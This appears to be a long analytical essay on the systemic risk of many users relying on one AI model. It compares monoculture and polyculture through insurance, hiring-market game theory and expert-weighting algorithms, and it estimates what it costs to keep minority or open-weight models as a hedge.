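Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI Resilience Challenge*. Its main finding, according to the university's *AI Resilience* (2026), is that AI systems that seem independent can have the same underlying weaknesses, so failures could spread across many businesses and whole industries. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) explains that the report separates *concentration risk*, which comes from depending on the same suppliers, from *correlation risk*, in which different systems make similar mistakes. Adding a second cloud provider would reduce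 concentration risk but not the correlation risk that comes from similar training data.

Insurers rely on their customers' losses being mostly independent. Suppose an insurer has 100 customers, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the chance of ten or more is below one in ten million. If all the claims come from failures of one shared AI supplier, there is a 1% chance of 100 claims at once. The insurer expects one claim a year in both cases, but needs far more money in reserve in the second. *AI risks could push insurers to their limits* (2026) describes a study that explains why such risks are becoming harder to price.

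The Zurich report is based on interviews with 36 of the insurer's own executives and 14 outside specialists. It is good evidence that people in the industry see the problem, but it does not measure how often such failures happen or how much they cost, so a regulator can't use it to estimate ρ.

Using different types of AI might help more than using different brands. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulate financial decisions by algorithms that learn through trial and error and by language models that reason from a prompt, and study what the difference means for financial stability. Systems that reach decisions in such different ways may be less likely to make the same mistake, though they could still depend on the same cloud provider.

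### When an extra model adds danger

Some failures could harm everyone, even if the model that fails has few users. An AI agent might damage a payment network, or a criminal might use a poorly protected model to attack a hospital. The criminal can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so a society with four well-protected models and one badly protected one is about as exposed as if all five were badly protected. Giving the badly protected model less weight does not help, because the criminal needs only one account.

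The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) describes a risk of this kind. It finds that the limited data on real-world use consistently indicate that frontier models can discover large numbers of software vulnerabilities, many of them serious. Financial firms would then have to repair more vulnerabilities in less time. The US order against Fable 5 in June followed a dispute over a similar danger.

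Whether several models lower or raise total risk depends on how much harm a single failure can do regardless of the model's share of users. Call this harm c, as a fraction of the harm from a failure that hits all users, and add it for every model that fails. With the square rule and users split equally, moving from one model to d models reduces the expected harm to users by

q(1 − q)(1 − ρ)(d − 1)/d

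but adds (d − 1)qc, because there are d − 1 more models that could fail. Total risk therefore falls only if

c < (1 − q)(1 − ρ)/d

With q = 10% and ρ = 0.4, five models are more dangerous than one if c exceeds 0.108, meaning that one failure can do more than about 11% of the harm of a complete failure whatever the model's share. For two models the limit is 0.27. At c = 0.05, three models would be best. For bad pension advice, c is probably close to zero, since a model with no users can do almost no damage. For models that could help someone carry out a major cyberattack, c may be close to 1, and then even a second model raises total risk.

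A minimum weight can make this worse because it also keeps a model with a known dangerous flaw in use. In a country of fifty million households, a minimum of 0.05% would keep 25,000 households on that model. If each has an independent one in 10,000 chance of triggering a severe incident in a round, the chance of at least one in that round is 92%.

### A safety threshold for entry to the pool

A society can set a safety threshold that a model must meet before it gets any weight, and run fixed share only on the models that pass. If a model later turns out to be dangerous, society can treat it as a sleeping expert, with zero weight until its developer fixes it.

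Each model in a larger pool has to meet a stricter threshold. If society accepts a 1% chance per year that at least one model causes a severe incident, a single model may have a 1% chance, but each of five may have only about 0.2%. Proving the lower figure takes more testing. If testers can reproduce the incident in independent trials, 300 trials without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but showing that it is below 0.2% takes about 1,500.

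Tests also miss some dangerous models. Suppose 10% of candidates are dangerous, and a test rejects 90% of those and passes every safe one. About 1.1% of the models that pass are then dangerous. A pool of five models that pass has about a 5% chance of containing at least one dangerous model, compared with 41% without the test. That is still almost five times the risk of using a single model that passes.

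If every developer trains its models to pass the same test, the models may become more alike, and the dangerous ones may share whatever flaw the test misses. Varying the tests would make this less likely.

The threshold should measure severe or irreversible harm, because a threshold on average performance would exclude the minority models that a hedge needs. Pension model B should pass even though its advice has been worse than A's for ten years, as long as households can recover from its mistakes. Model C should fail however good its average performance is, because it can empty every account in one round.

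## Why individual users may hold too little minority weight

A model that meets the safety threshold still needs users, but few people have a reason to use it. Households that use model B bear the loss from its worse advice, while everyone shares the benefit of keeping it in business.

### The hedge as a game

Suppose ten pension funds of equal size choose between models A and B for their members. For 1,000 rounds, B's loss is 0.2 higher than A's. There is a 20% chance that the two models then swap places for another 1,000 rounds. If they do, and B is still in business and someone has recorded both models' results, each fund loses about 30 more than necessary before it moves to B. If B has closed, each fund loses an extra 200. B's survival saves each fund about 170 if the swap happens, or about 34 on average.

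A fund can support B by giving it 5% of its decisions. This adds 10 to the fund's own loss over the first 1,000 rounds and, let us say, raises B's chance of survival by ten percentage points. The table shows one fund's average gain, compared with a world in which no fund uses B:

| | None of the other nine supports B | All of the other nine support B |
|---|---|---|
| This fund uses only A | 0 | 30.6 |
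| This fund gives B 5% of its decisions | −6.6 | 24.0 |

Supporting B leaves a fund 6.6 worse off whatever the others do, so all ten funds use only A and gain nothing. Each would gain 24 if they all supported B. Economists call this a public-good problem because the funds that support B cannot exclude the others from the benefit.

The ten funds together gain from supporting B if the chance of a swap is above 6%. A fund acting alone gains only if the chance is above 59%, because it gets a tenth of the benefit from its own contribution. Fifty million separate households would have almost no reason to contribute at any probability.

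Private advantages can narrow this gap. A fund that already uses B may notice the swap sooner than its competitors. If that lets it move all its decisions 100 rounds earlier, it saves another 20. Supporting B is then worthwhile for that fund when the chance of a swap is above 27%, provided the other nine support B too. B's owners may also keep it available at a loss, hoping to win the whole market later. But they would weigh the expense against the fees they expect, which could be much smaller than the losses users would avoid.

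### Two firms and a shared algorithm

In the pension game, the harm comes only after conditions change. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that sensible individual choices can produce too much reliance on one algorithm even in a world that never changes. Their model is about hiring:

1. Two firms face the same candidates, whose true values neither firm knows.
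2. Each firm chooses how to rank them. It can use its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.
3. The firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Take three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0. The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each additional pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Suppose a human evaluator puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm does so 59.8% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

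| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and get 1.236, less than the 1.241 they would have got if both had kept their evaluators. When the shared ranking puts the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person. Two independent evaluators rarely both make that mistake. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time with the shared algorithm and 11.6% of the time with two evaluators.

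The average is highest, at about 1.253, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its own evaluator. But the firm using the evaluator gets only 1.229 and would rather switch to the algorithm. A household using model B is in a similar position.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a trap exists whenever two conditions hold:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about first place, the first choice in either ranking is better on average than the second choice in the same ranking. The firm that hires second then gains from a fresh ranking.
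- The firm that hires second does better if its competitor used a less accurate ranking, since a less accurate competitor leaves better candidates behind.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the evaluators. By the first condition, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm prefers its own evaluator. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where that firm does equally well with either. By the second condition, a firm with an evaluator does worse against a competitor with this algorithm than against one with an evaluator, so two firms sharing the algorithm also do worse than two firms with evaluators. A very slight further improvement makes both firms prefer the algorithm but still leaves them worse off than before it existed.

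Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold with three candidates if each candidate's score contains normally distributed errors. Sharing an algorithm makes no difference under Plackett–Luce, another standard model of rankings. In one case with 15 candidates, sharing helps.

The harm is also small in the calculated cases. In one example with three candidates, total value falls by about 4% when both firms adopt the algorithm. With three firms and four candidates, the average value per hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. In the example above, firms end up worse off than without the algorithm only if it puts the best candidate first between 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. The range in which too many firms use the algorithm is wider, because up to about 64% they would still do better on average if one of them kept its own evaluator.

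*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which two firms' AI agents can read either applicants' CVs or their letters, which are equally informative. If the agents read different sources, 73% of each firm's hires are highly productive, versus 69% if they read the same one. But AI agents may be bad at choosing differently from each other. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices even when the payoffs rewarded different ones, while people learned to choose differently. If households let AI agents pick their advisers, the agents might converge on A even faster.

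### Many independent evaluators can find the best candidates

Independent judgement can be worth much more when there are many firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a large job market in which every firm's estimate of an applicant is the applicant's true value plus an error. The error is the same for all firms under monoculture and independent across firms under polyculture. Applicants outnumber jobs, and each applicant takes their best offer.

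Under polyculture, an applicant gets a job if at least one firm's estimate is above the cutoff for an offer, so only the applicant's highest estimate matters. Suppose errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and one applicant is better than another by 0.1. In a single evaluation, the worse applicant scores higher 45% of the time. With 100 independent evaluations each, the worse applicant's highest score beats the better applicant's highest score only about 0.3% of the time. As the number of firms grows, the market hires almost exactly the best applicants, even though firms share no information and every firm's estimates are poor.

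This requires the probability of an error to fall faster than exponentially as the error gets bigger, as it does for the normal distribution. For errors with long tails, where huge overestimates are more common, Peng and Garg (2024) prove in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* that the market instead hires at random in the limit, because each applicant's highest score is mostly a fluke. In their simulation with exponentially distributed errors, which lie between these cases, adding firms makes little difference.

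Not all applicants benefit from polyculture. Under monoculture, anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm, so everyone hired goes to their first choice. Polyculture also favours people who can send more applications. The mechanism applies to only some uses of AI. An applicant needs only one good evaluation to get a job, but a household that follows A's advice gains nothing if B's would have been better.

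### Replies from defenders of monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan give three reasons to doubt that independent judgements make polyculture better. The simplest is that the judgements are not independent. Hiring managers share a bias towards attractive candidates, and algorithms learn from overlapping data and read the same CVs.

They also argue that markets correct much of the problem. If all its competitors use the same information, a firm that finds new information can hire the good people the others overlook. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) show in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms sharing an algorithm need not make identical decisions. If they all interview its top candidates, they compete for the same people, and total welfare can improve greatly if they use its scores strategically instead.

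Their last reply is that one system can combine everything the separate ones know. They simulated 1,000 candidates whose true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Every estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. They compared three arrangements:

- *Ordinary monoculture*: all firms use one estimate of each candidate.
- *Polyculture*: each firm has its own independent estimate.
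- *Ensemble monoculture*: all firms use the average of the estimates that the firms have under polyculture.

In every case, the ensemble produced the best hires on average over 1,000 runs. Polyculture was a close second, and ordinary monoculture was further behind. The order was the same whether firms took turns hiring one person each or filled ten jobs each at the same time.

In a short calculation, when hiring relies on one shared estimate, the people hired are on average 89% as far above the mean as the best possible group. Averaging 25 independent estimates raises this to 99.5%, but if the estimates' errors had a correlation of 0.4, even an unlimited number of estimates would reach only 95%. Correlated errors therefore weaken the case for an ensemble as well as for polyculture.

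Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such an ensemble is always practical. One firm may give candidates a personality test while another reads their social media, and a central system would have to do both for everyone. An ensemble of hiring managers would need every manager's opinion of every candidate. AI models are easier to combine because a program can send the same question to all of them, but someone has to pay for the extra answers.

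### How bad can individual choices be?

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2025) proves that firms choosing individually achieve at least half of the best possible total value in a more general version of the hiring model, with any number of firms and sources of advice. This holds in any equilibrium, a situation in which no firm gains by changing its choice alone. The *price of anarchy*, which is the best possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, is therefore at most 2.

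The proof compares the hires in an equilibrium with those in the best arrangement. Some of the people a firm would hire in the best arrangement have already gone to other firms in the equilibrium. If these people make up at least half of the best total, the equilibrium already includes that half. If not, most of the value is in people who are still available when the firm's turn comes. Each firm could switch to the advice it would use in the best arrangement and expect to do at least as well as if it hired them. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least half of the best total.

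This limit cannot be tightened, as an example shows. One candidate is worth 1, another almost 1, and the rest nothing. One source of advice always identifies the best candidate, while another reliably puts both good candidates near the top without showing which they are. If there are many firms, they may all choose the first source. Only one of them can then hire the best candidate, and the others almost always hire someone worth nothing. If they all used the second source, they would hire both good candidates and nearly double the total value hired.

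A guarantee of half the best total rules out a collapse but still allows a serious loss. It holds only if no hire has negative value and every source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If a biased source could be up to twice as likely to get the order wrong as right, the guarantee would fall to one fifth of the best total. With no limit on bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. Kleinberg and Raghavan had already shown that if some hires do more harm than good, the total can be negative in equilibrium even when the best arrangement would make it positive.

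### Static models and later shifts

None of these hiring models includes a change in conditions. In them, a second opinion is valuable because it corrects mistakes today, whereas model B in the pension example makes today's decisions worse. The price-of-anarchy limit therefore doesn't guarantee that users will keep half of the best possible protection against a shift.

The argument that markets correct the problem is also weaker when the benefit of a minority model comes only after conditions change. A firm that finds overlooked candidates profits at once, and its competitors cannot hire the same people. But a fund that keeps B loses money until conditions change, and its competitors can then copy it. In the pension game, a fund with 5% of its decisions with B when the swap comes saves only about 1.5 before everyone else moves too.

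*When Shippers Become Algorithms* studies a freight market in which prices, capacities and ratings react to the choices of AI agents. The agents agreed as strongly on the first day as static models predict, but how long this lasted depended on the market's institutions, not on the mix of AI models. When a popular haulier runs out of trucks, customers go elsewhere. This correction is probably weaker for AI, because the provider of a popular model can usually add computers to serve more users.

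### Could one ensemble run fixed share?

A central ensemble, rather than individual users, could keep weight on minority models. If it ran fixed share over its member models and served everyone, it would bear all the losses from using B and get all the benefits, so the public-good problem would disappear. It could also ask every model every question, so it would see B's advice even when it followed A's.

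But Hedden and Raghavan's simulation averages the models equally, which is not fixed share. The ensemble would need feedback on how good each answer turned out to be, and members that fail in different ways. Cohen and colleagues examine when one dataset can produce several such models. If a mistake comes from random choices made during training rather than from a gap in the data, retraining with different ones can help. They prove that under suitable conditions, the chance that all the models fail on a given case then shrinks exponentially with the number of models.

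Competition may also push companies to drop minority models. In the earlier two-model example, fixed share keeps B at about 2.5% and adds 0.005 to the loss per round. A company running the ensemble could remove that extra loss by dropping B. Customers comparing it with its competitors would see better results immediately but discover the missing protection only after a shift. To prevent this, the company's contract would have to require a minimum weight, and someone would have to check that the company kept to it.

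### The same problem among scientists

Philosophers of science have long asked a similar question about research: if every scientist works on the most promising theory, who tests the others? Philip Kitcher's 1990 paper on the division of cognitive labour gave an influential answer. *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), a set of lecture slides, summarises it as the claim that scientists who want fame may make science more successful than scientists who want only the truth.

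Suppose ten scientists can choose between a method with a 60% chance of success and an independent one with a 30% chance. If each scientist picks the method more likely to succeed, no one tries the other, and the community succeeds 60% of the time. It would succeed 72% of the time if at least one scientist tried each method. But if those who worked on a successful method share the credit equally, a scientist can expect 6% of the credit as one of ten on the better method, or 30% as the only one on the other. Scientists seeking credit therefore end up split, with seven on the better method and three on the other.

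AI developers have a similar incentive, since a company with an unusual design could win a large market if it succeeds. Users lack this incentive because a household that helps keep B in business gets no comparable reward. Kitcher's argument therefore gives more reason to expect variety among developers than among the models people use.

Kevin Zollman studied how long disagreement should last. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his model using doctors who know that an old drug works half the time and wonder whether a new one is slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor prescribes the drug that seems better, then learns from their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to. If early results for the new drug are unlucky and everyone hears about them, all the doctors may abandon it, and then they get no further evidence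 that could correct the mistake. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but more often agreed on the better drug.

Stubborn doctors can also preserve disagreement, but if they are both stubborn and poorly connected to each other, the disagreement lasts too long. Zollman writes that diversity should "not stay around so long as to hinder the convergence to one action" (quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*).

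Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with many other settings, running each at least 10,000 times. Fewer connections between researchers helped only when there were few researchers, little data per round and almost no difference between the options' success rates. When the difference was larger, limiting communication only slowed learning. Zollman's simulations used success rates of 0.5 and 0.501, which take about a million trials to tell apart with reasonable confidence, compared with about 100 trials for 0.5 and 0.6.

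When the difference is that small, choosing the wrong drug also does little harm, causing one extra failure per 1,000 patients. The result is therefore only weak support for isolating groups of AI users from one another, especially in tasks such as coding, where evidence accumulates quickly. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues more broadly that many methods for improving group decisions work by preserving a variety of solutions for longer.

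In Zollman's model, however, the better drug never changes, so diversity is no longer needed once everyone agrees on that drug. A hedge against a shift remains useful because the best model may change again. This favors open communication about results and a small permanent share for minority models rather than a long period of disagreement. Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) study a situation closer to this one. In their simulations, scientists left to themselves were sometimes less successful than they would have been with active encouragement to pursue unpopular, risky research.

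### Who could hold the minority share

A large buyer may have enough at stake to support B without being told to. In the pension game, a buyer that makes a fraction f of all decisions gets that fraction of the benefit from its own contribution, so it gains from supporting B if 34f is more than 10. That requires about 29% of the market. Few companies are that large, but a national health service might be, and smaller buyers could sign a joint contract.

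Governments could give minority models part of their own work, such as translating documents or checking tax returns. They can accept a small loss for years on the public's behalf, and they would see the results. But they may prefer a domestic company's model to the one that would be the best hedge, and they can also withdraw a model, as the US order of June 2026 showed.

A regulator could require all ten funds to support B, giving each the gain of 24. Since every fund would have the same extra loss, none could attract customers by avoiding it. But funds could comply with little extra loss by choosing a near copy of A, so the rule would have to require evidence that the second model does well where A fails. Requiring the same mix everywhere could also make all the funds fail together, as the regulator's dilemma shows.

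Hedden and Raghavan report that some critics of monoculture would go further and make it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. That would limit A's share without ensuring that the remaining decisions go to a useful alternative. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and correct, because every decision comes from the same ranking.

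*Routing services*, which send each customer's questions to different models, could change the weights fastest and already see many of the results. But their operators, like those of a central ensemble, would be tempted to drop B, and a failure in the service could affect every customer at once.

Whoever holds the share could also set it badly. In the pension game, the full benefit of keeping B is 34 per fund, and each percentage point of decisions given to B adds 2 to a fund's loss. The hedge is worthwhile at 5%, but above 17% it does more harm than good. An authority that gave a favoured model 20% would leave everyone worse off than if nobody had hedged. It might also be reluctant to admit the mistake, since it could always say the shift had not come yet.

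Deliberate misuse would be harder to detect. An authority that decides which models advise millions of people could favour those that support its policies and call the choice a hedge. Publishing the formula for the weights and letting outsiders check the results would each leave less room for this. Several independent holders with small shares would be safer than one with a large share, because a model that one excluded for political reasons could still get support from another.

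## What it costs to keep several models, and when the hedge pays

An authority that keeps model B in use accepts B's worse advice and also has to pay to run B, test it and employ people who know how it works. Some of these costs rise with every decision B makes, while others are fixed. A minimum weight keeps B's use small, so the fixed costs are more likely to make a hedge not worthwhile.

### Costs that grow with use

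Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, is a realistic candidate for a minority model. It has *open weights*, so anyone can download and run it. Amazon (2026) tested it on coding tasks from its own businesses whose data it had kept out of training. Ergo completed 65.4% of them, compared with 85.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If a failed task counts as a loss of 1, the gap in average loss is 0.2, the same as between A and B in the two-model example. Moving 2.5% of such tasks from Opus 5.5 to Ergo would lower the success rate by half a percentage point.

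A weaker model is often cheaper to run. Ergo cost $1.41 per task on average. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports Amazon's estimate that this was a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, so Opus cost about $14. But the article advises companies to compare the cost of an accepted result, including retries and human review. Using Ergo saves about $12.70 per task but raises the chance of failure by 20 percentage points, so it is cheaper as long as a failure costs less than about $64 to find and repair. Giving a weaker model a minority share of low-stakes work could therefore save money. For pension advice, where one bad decision can cost a household thousands, the price of running the model hardly matters.

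The saving also depends on the task. Bien, in *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, ran the same podcast-processing agent on Ergo and Opus 5.5, using a single transcript. Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35 and produced 20 verified links, while Opus 5.5 cost $1.04 and produced 32. Opus 5.5 was therefore three to five times as expensive, well short of ten times. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that this open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot costs half as much as Opus 5.5 for the same amount of text and scores higher than Ergo on most public tests.

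### Costs that come with each model

Training a competitor to the leader is by far the largest cost. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's total computing bill at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $110 million a day. Not all of that went to training, but governments are unlikely to spend even a tenth of it on a hedge.

Public programmes are much smaller. OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open European language models, started in 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, less than Anthropic now spends in half a day. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Such a model is very unlikely to match the leading model. Its value as a hedge depends on whether it works where the leading model fails, and outsiders can at least use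 its training data to check how much the two have in common.

The other costs per model are small by comparison:

- *Licence*: Ergo's licence lets anyone run, modify and redistribute the model without a fee, subject to conditions. A company that sells access to it needs a separate agreement with Amazon if its group's revenue is above $20 million in any 12 months.
- *Storage*: a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which costs roughly $50 a month at typical cloud prices.
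- *Evaluation*: the experiments in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* cost about $270, or $560 with all the trial runs, for up to 67 models. A program could mark most of the answers. If an expert needed 20 minutes for each of 300 pension cases, marking would take 100 hours per model.
- *Integration*: Willison tried Kimi K3.1 Pro with a general command that works with any service compatible with OpenAI's interface, so connecting a new model can take minutes. Getting it to behave takes longer. In Bien's run, Ergo followed the example format less closely than Opus did and included a personal topic that Opus had asked about first.

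Staff will probably cost more than everything on this list. Even one engineer at $200,000 a year costs several hundred times as much as storing the model and rerunning those benchmark tests.

### How good a free standby is

A society can avoid training costs by keeping an open-weight model that someone else has paid for. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far such models trail the best closed ones. For each open model, Raschka took its score on a common index and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. The lag grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

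Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, finds four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Amazon's results show a similar contrast. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 by 77.9% to 71.3% on DeepSWE, a public coding test, but completed only 58.6% of Amazon's private tasks, 27 percentage points behind Opus. Developers of open models may tune them for public tests, or Amazon's tasks may just be different. Either way, a standby that has to do unfamiliar work is probably more than three months behind.

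### Cheaper running, dearer frontier

The cost of running a model of a given quality is falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, cost 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at a rate of 75-fold per year, which slows to 4.7-fold after two years.

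These figures are rough, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates ranging from threefold to 1,000-fold per year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Even the slower rates make a standby much cheaper to run. If running one costs $1 million this year, the same quality would cost about $45,000 in two years at a 4.7-fold yearly fall, and about $6,000 at a 13-fold fall. Staff and testing would then account for nearly all of the cost.

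However, the price falls only for a fixed level of performance, and the leading model keeps improving. A standby that never improves falls further behind, so the loss from using it grows. To keep the gap constant, society has to replace the standby with newer models, which are more expensive at first, and somebody has to pay to develop them. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold per year, from $433 million in 2023. Falling prices therefore make it cheap to keep a copy of an older model, but they don't make an independent competitor at the frontier affordable.

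### Security work and misuse

Each extra model needs access controls, monitoring and updates, and open models are also available to attackers. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The Centre attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The weaknesses they exploit are not new, so ordinary security practice still works, but organisations have less time to get it right. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, an open model, turned published Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks for roughly $1,000.

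This harm counts against the hedge when the authority pays for a powerful new model and releases it openly. If a model's weights are already public, giving it 2.5% of decisions adds nothing to what criminals can do with it. The authority could keep such a powerful model closed, but then only the authority could bring it back into service, and the danger from extra models would depend on how well the authority guarded the files.

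### From dollars to loss per round

To compare these expenses with losses from bad decisions, suppose a public agency makes a million decisions a month and each completely wrong one costs $10. A loss of 1 for a whole month is then $10 million. If each round lasts a month, *upkeep* of 0.01 per round is $100,000 a month, which would pay for several engineers, regular expert testing and a contract with a second supplier.

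For an agency with 10,000 such decisions a month, upkeep of the same team would be 1 per round, as much as the agency could lose if every decision went completely wrong. Small users should therefore share a standby or go without one, which is another reason for a joint contract.

### What it costs to move

People who change models need new contracts and training, and they make mistakes while they learn. Let D be the loss from moving every decision from one model to another. A move pays for itself only if

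gap between the models × rounds the new leader will last > D

When D = 10, the new leader has to last more than 50 rounds if the gap is 0.2 and more than 1,000 if the gap is 0.01, so a society should ignore most changes of leader between similar models.

*Competitive ratio versus regret minimization* also has an algorithm that allows for such moves without knowing how long a stretch will last. On every stretch of τ rounds in a total of T, it keeps regret with d models, including the loss from moving, to the order of

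√((D + 1) × τ × ln(dT))

Raising D from 0 to 3 doubles the bound, and raising it to 99 multiplies it by ten. When moving carries no penalty, no algorithm can achieve a better rate on every stretch. The paper leaves open whether the bound could depend less strongly on D.

The algorithm has essentially zero regret against one model, called the *base expert*. A society could choose the current leader as its base expert, and hedging would then risk almost nothing compared with always using that model. But the algorithm gives the other models almost no weight until the evidence favours them, so someone would have to keep them available and score them in a way that doesn't depend on their being used.

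In the two-model example, the loss from moving weight hardly affects the choice between Hedge and fixed share. If the models swap, fixed share makes the equivalent of about 1.4 complete moves over 2,000 rounds, and Hedge about 1.0. With D = 10, fixed share loses only about 4 more from moving weight. Real losses vary from round to round, though, which makes the weights go back and forth. Changing the weights only once every ten rounds would avoid much of this movement. It would also delay recovery by at most ten rounds, adding about 2 to the loss.

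### How many models are worth combining

If society pools several models' answers, each new model adds less than the one before. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* turns this into a limit on the size of the pool. Suppose k models have errors with the same variance σ² and the same correlation ρ with one another. The variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Adding one more model lowers it by σ²(1 − ρ)/(k(k + 1)). Let λ be the gain in accuracy per unit of variance removed, and c the cost of another model, also measured in accuracy. The addition pays as long as λσ²(1 − ρ)/(k(k + 1)) is at least c. Solving for k gives the last pool size at which it does:

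k* = ½ × (−1 + √(1 + 4λσ²(1 − ρ)/c))

The best pool has about k* + 1 models. The table uses λσ² = 0.1, a plausible value for models that are each wrong about a fifth of the time:

| Cost of another model, as accuracy | Models worth pooling, ρ = 0.4 | Models worth pooling, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 2 | 1 |
| 0.2 points | 6 | 3 |
| 0.02 points | 17 | 10 |

The number of models worth pooling grows roughly with the square root of the fall in price, so a 13-fold fall would multiply it by about 3.6. The 0.8 column is probably more realistic, because the formula requires the correlation between the models' underlying scores, which is higher than the correlation in whether they answer correctly. On the MATH-500 mathematics test, the two correlations were 0.78 and 0.53.

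Even if extra models cost nothing, shared errors would limit how accurate a vote among them could be. In the paper's standard model, a vote among infinitely many models that are each wrong 20% of the time is still wrong about 9% of the time when the correlation between their errors is 0.4, and 17% when it is 0.8. The formula also assumes that the models are equally good, which minority models are not, and nobody has yet tested whether it predicts the best pool size on new data.

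The calculation doesn't account for a shift. If A alone comes out best, pooling B's answers with A's isn't worthwhile today, but keeping B in reserve might be.

### The break-even chance of a shift

Before any upkeep, fixed share beats Hedge in the two-model example if the chance of a swap is above about 6%. It loses 9.3 more than Hedge over 2,000 rounds if the models never swap, and 153.7 less if they swap halfway. With upkeep, the break-even chance is

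(9.3 + upkeep) ÷ (9.3 + 153.7)

where upkeep is the total over 2,000 rounds. Now charge fixed share 0.01 per round for keeping B available, and charge Hedge nothing, since it lets B's use fall to almost zero. The upkeep comes to 20, more than twice the extra loss from worse decisions, and the break-even chance rises to 18%.

The case for the hedge also weakens if B is no better than A after A fails. If their failures are rare and equally likely, the chance of this is close to the correlation between them. The table shows how likely A's failure has to be for fixed share to pay:

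| Gap between the models | Chance that B is no better when A fails | No upkeep | Upkeep 0.01 | Upkeep 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 12% | 41% | never pays |
| 0.2 | 0 | 6% | 18% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 3% | 8% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 9% | 29% | never pays |
| 0.2 | 80% | 26% | 80% | never pays |

A wider gap between the models makes the hedge more attractive, because it hardly changes the premium but makes a swap much more harmful. The table assumes that the gap is as large after the swap as before. If B were much worse than A now but only slightly better later, the hedge would look far less attractive.

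A swap also has to last for the hedge to be worthwhile. Over a 1,000-round swap, fixed share saves more than 150 compared with Hedge, but it saves only about 2 in the first 100 rounds because most decisions still follow A. Two hundred rounds of upkeep would cancel out that early saving. With a learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1, fixed share would save about 11 in those 100 rounds, so a society that expects short shifts gains more from responding quickly than from a bigger minimum weight.

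### Three ways to decide

Nobody has a good estimate of the chance of a swap, and people who can't agree on probabilities may prefer a rule that does without them. The choice of rule matters here. The table gives total losses over 2,000 rounds, including upkeep of 0.01 per round for the two policies that keep B available:

| After round 1,000 | Hedge | Fixed share | Everyone uses the leader, and B is only tested |
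|---|---|---|---|
| A stays better | 407 | 436 | 420 |
| A and B swap | 600 | 466 | 450 |
| A gets as bad as B, and B does not improve | 607 | 631 | 620 |

The first comparison is between Hedge and fixed share alone. Minimising *expected loss* requires a probability for each row. With probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, fixed share has the lower expected loss, at 462 against 466 for Hedge. With 75%, 15% and 10%, Hedge has the lower expected loss, at 456 against 460 for fixed share, so a disagreement over five percentage points is enough to change the choice.

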